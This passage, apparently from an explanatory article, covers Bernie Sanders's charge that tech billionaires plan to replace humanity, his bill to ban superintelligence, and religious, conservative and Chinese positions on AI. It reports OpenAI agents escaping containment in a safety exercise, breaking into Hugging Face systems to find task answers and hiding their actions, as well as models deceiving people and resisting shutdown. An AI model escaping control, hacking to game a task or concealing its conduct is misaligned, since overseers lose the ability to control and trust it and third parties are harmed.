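Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarizes the rest of the column in Ukrainian. Sanders cites Neuralink, whose implants Musk wants to use for symbiosis with AI. He says that Thiel has moved to Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, has called for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. He also says that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has been trying to persuade religious leaders, including the pope, that AI may be conscious. Sanders cites polls on safeguards, distrust of executives and human survival to argue that the public wants none of this. He repeated the argument in a video that November, according to Shorouk News' *السيناتور الأمريكي بيرني ساندرز*.

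These examples differ in how well they support the charge. Altman's essay fits it best, because he wrote that humanity would either merge with machines or fade, though he hoped to avoid fading. The passages on Amodei and Olah fit worst. Amodei said that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious and that his company is open to the possibility, but someone can hold that view without wanting AI to replace humans. Shorouk News also reports that Sanders described Olah as hoping for a world in which AI flourishes alongside humanity, which is a hope for coexistence rather than replacement.

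Sanders made the same connection in an exchange a few days before the column. When Musk expressed concern about the feelings of AI systems, Sanders answered that people should worry instead about the pain AI might cause humanity, according to Common Dreams' *'Humans First'* (2026). A government can worry about both, and if AI systems can suffer, that is another reason not to rush to build them. Sanders could therefore have used Musk's concern to support his own bill.

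### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced that bill on 3 September, six weeks before the column, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. His immediate reason was that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a task. The agents had also tried to hide their actions.

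The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause other advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules. Some accounts of the column conflate these measures and make the ban sound temporary. InternetUA's *Сенатор США звинуватив технологічних мільярдерів у планах замінити людство* (2026) reports that the ban would last until a federal body could guarantee safety, and РБК-Україна's *ШІ може загрожувати людству* describes it similarly. The original announcement, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, explicitly distinguishes the two measures.

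The regulator would be a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

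Casar said the bill would not pause every AI system, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception test is very broad. A strict regulator could apply it to products already on sale, because today's models have deceived people in safety experiments.

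Employees of AI companies were among the bill's supporters. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Supporters who think it could go extremely right are not rejecting posthuman futures on principle, but they backed the bill alongside people who want no successor of any kind.

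President Donald Trump took the opposite position, telling the United Nations that week that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. But he also said that official documents should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* infers that he did not know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. If so, he was probably promising to encourage AI in general.

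The bill faces a Republican Congress and was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the same pause and ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

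### Conservatives against transhumanism

American conservatives had made transhumanism a political target before Sanders did. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, gave his *War Room* programme a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, and wrote the foreword to Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023). Allen treats transhumanism as a rival religion whose followers look to technology companies for eternal life, a mind far above the human one and escape from the body. He therefore objects partly to the goal itself, and would consider a merger with machines a false salvation even if it worked perfectly and hurt nobody.

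In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a conference of national conservatives that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He argued that AI as companies were building it worked against ordinary working people and would give more power to a rich elite. Fukuyama had also based political equality on a shared human nature, but he was thinking mainly of drugs and genetic changes. Hawley applied the argument to software that does people's jobs without changing their biology. His version is relevant to more voters, since far more of them have jobs that AI could do than are likely to get a brain implant.

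Bannon also signed an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The statement would therefore allow superintelligence once those conditions were met. Allen's view gives no reason to lift a ban just because the engineering has improved, so the Sanders bill, with its permanent ban, is closer to Allen's position than the statement is.

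Axios notes that Bannon and Sanders have also both campaigned against data centres. A conservative columnist in The Blaze, who had fought Sanders over health care and the Green New Deal, found it jarring to agree with so much of Sanders's December 2025 article. The columnist and Sanders both feared what would happen if a few technology companies controlled a tool as powerful as AI.

The alliance had a public platform in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation at a Washington hotel, where Sanders spoke on the 15th. The name "pro-human" is useful for a coalition because members need only say which side they are on, much as in Williams's example of visiting aliens, and need not agree on what threatens the human side. A trade unionist may worry about unemployment, an AI researcher about extinction, and a religious conservative about embryo selection. They can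 all support a ban on superintelligence, but they might disagree about a law on brain implants, since most Americans favour implants that help paralysed people move.

### Complaints of caricature and distraction

Transhumanists can reasonably say that Sanders and Allen caricature them. Bostrom's healthy 170-year-old may have no interest in conquering anything, and Ćirković says most transhumanists do not want humanity to die out. Sanders attributes a single programme to people who disagree about whether humans should upgrade themselves, build successors or keep AI as a tool.

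Sanders also leaves out that some of them wanted more government oversight. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump's resistance to it had put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all supported it. People carrying out a plan to replace humanity would not obviously ask the government to supervise them. Sanders can answer that they kept investing while they asked, and that what they build matters more than what they request. That answer is strong, but it works just as well if none of them is a transhumanist, because companies competing for profit could produce the same machines.

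Other critics think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from AI companies. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks of one another that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, just as the firms were seeking valuations near a trillion dollars. On this view, a rogue agent also advertises the product's power. The article calls the nightmare of a ruthless superior mind "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up", and argues that people imagine such a mind as ruthless because ruthless people have run the world for five centuries.

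Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, similarly places the greatest risk in military contractors such as Altman and Musk rather than in the technology. Unlike most people who call the subject a distraction, he takes the talk of merging seriously, as a sign that such men want automated systems to replace democratic government.

Some on the left reject this opposition between machines and owners. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips answers those who dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that helps a company by exaggerating the power of its product. Phillips accepts that the hype exists but argues that organised labour and state regulation should confront the dangers together. Another piece in Common Dreams says that nobody can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while the industry treats it as a business plan.

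The hype explanation also does not fit the bill's supporters well. A company may gain from frightening stories about its product, but an engineer who endorses prison sentences for building the next version is unlikely to be trying to raise the share price. The distraction argument is better as a warning about priorities. If Congress spent a year on superintelligence and did nothing about surveillance or lost wages, the critics would have been right that it was a distraction from those problems, even if the danger was real.

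The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that supports faster development, called the ban a profound mistake that would slow medicine and research and keep prices high for families. ITIF (2026) argued from the benefits to people now alive and did not defend posthumans. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Neither had to answer the charge of transhumanism, which Sanders had not yet made in September.

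### Pope Leo on surpassing the human

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, issued in May 2026, is about the human person in the age of AI. In the passages Sanders used, as Інше ТВ renders them, Leo warns against an anti-human vision that reduces a person to data, a cog in a machine or a commodity, and says that humanity, with all its greatness and vulnerability, must never be replaced or surpassed.

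Surpassing people is different from replacing them. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so the pope's warning makes more sense as a claim about worth than as one about ability. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, not because of what they can do, so a machine that could do everything better would still not be worth more. Faggella's argument for a worthy successor depends on ranking beings by their abilities, and a Catholic can reject it without disputing his claims about future machines.

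Christians hope that humans will become more than they are. Dante coined the word *trasumanar* for passing beyond the human on the way into heaven. Thiel, who calls himself a Christian, used this tradition in his interview with Douthat to argue that transhumanism is too modest, because it would change the body but not the soul. For the pope, humans receive this change from God, whereas in an engineer's version some people would control what others become. The encyclical's warning therefore applies most clearly to replacing humans and to treating people as raw material. It is harder to apply to the healthy 170-year-old, because the Church runs thousands of hospitals and does not object to people living longer.

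Unlike most writing about existential risk, this reasoning also does not depend on probabilities. By this reasoning, a succession in which nobody suffered would be wrong for the same reason as a violent one. But the argument gives little help to an official deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. Similar arguments are made outside the Catholic Church. In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, American evangelicals declared that no technology should ever usurp the stewardship that God had entrusted to humanity alone, or receive a human level of worth or moral agency.

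Leo returned to the subject on 30 October, in remarks to AI scientists reported by Catholic World News. He said that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, and that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thought many of the ethical principles were already known and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

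The point about responsibility holds whether or not an AI is conscious. Suppose a company registers its AI system as a legal person with $1,000 in its account, and the system causes a death. The family could sue the AI but collect only $1,000. Companies are also legal persons, and their shareholders already have some protection from liability, so lawmakers know the danger and some remedies, such as compulsory insurance. The pope's argument is a good reason not to grant an AI personhood for its owners' convenience. It applies less to a system that could suffer, which might need some protection from its owner even without the right to hold property.

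Thiel responded to the encyclical, Sanders writes, by calling the pope an agent of the Chinese communists.

### China's formula

Chinese officials use language close to the pope's. After Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

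The Chinese phrase appeared in the country's 2021 ethical norms for AI, in a passage on people's right to stop using a system or shut it down. It was not a response to Musk or Altman. The government repeated it in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Its context has since become more alarming. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

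"Human control" rules out a machine successor but leaves open which humans are in control. An AI that obeyed a small group of officials and watched everyone else would meet the requirement. Human control is also compatible with merging. China's government is promoting brain-computer interfaces as an industry of the future and plans to achieve major technical breakthroughs by 2027. Someone who believed Musk's argument could describe an implant as a way of keeping AI under human control.

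Sanders welcomed the idea of cooperation. He brought American and Chinese experts together at the Capitol in April 2026, and in September he urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be easier to check than a ban.

### What the legal texts cover

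The many speeches about posthumans have had limited effect on the law. Three texts come closest to the subject, each covering a different part of it: a recommendation on neurotechnology by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; a Utah law on legal personhood; and the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Case | UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Utah law (2024) | Sanders–Casar bill (2026) |
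|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult with a brain implant | Safeguards for consent and mental privacy | No effect | No effect, unless the implant connects to a banned AI |
| A mind uploaded to a computer | Outside its subject | Probably no legal personhood | Perhaps banned, if it counts as AI |
| A superintelligent AI | Outside its subject | No legal personhood, but legal to build | Banned |

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. These provisions would cover the headbands that Chinese schools tested on pupils. They are meant to protect the privacy and freedom of people who remain entirely human, and UNESCO's head at the time,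 Audrey Azoulay, likewise spoke of protecting the human mind. Concern about a posthuman future shaped neither the text nor the main speeches for it. The recommendation does not bind governments, and the United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence to include any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill therefore reflects the fear of a successor, but it doesn't mention the theory that transhumanists are planning one. In September, the sponsors justified it by saying that AI models had hacked into computers, created new viruses and begun to automate AI research. Sanders added the argument about transhumanist ideology in October, when the bill had been before Congress for weeks. The bill would forbid superintelligence just as strictly whether or not its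 makers intended it to take over. It would not stop Musk from selling implants, a clinic from selecting embryos, or anyone from becoming posthuman without superintelligent AI.

How much AI the bill would ban depends on whether it covers systems that match human performance or only those that exceed it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A program as good as a competent lawyer, accountant and programmer, but no better, would fall under the first wording and probably not the second. Both wordings include systems far less capable than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The difference matters in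 practice because OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said the model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence.

The ban's sponsors call it permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it. If it did work everywhere and forever, and technological maturity required superintelligence, it would leave humanity in what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

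Hawley's own legislation differs more sharply from his speeches, as it contains nothing that an atheist or a transhumanist would have to oppose. In the same month that he declared transhumanism incompatible with America, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill on testing advanced AI. According to a summary by Congress Docket, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses incidents including loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure. It also defines artificial superintelligence, partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. AI safety researchers, some of whom are transhumanists, use the same vocabulary.

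Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, but ideas about posthumans played little part in them. The same laws deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators were reacting largely to campaigns for the rights of nature, such as proposals to give rivers and lakes standing in court, and they added AI to the exclusions.

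Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, comes closer to addressing succession. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Responsibility for any harm would stay with people, as the pope wants. A legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine has feelings, so the declaration can only determine how courts must treat it. The rule about directors matters more for succession. It would make Milei's non-human corporations illegal, along with the last stage of the gradual handover that Ball described. But an owner could still appoint a human director who approved whatever the AI proposed, which would leave the AI in charge in practice.
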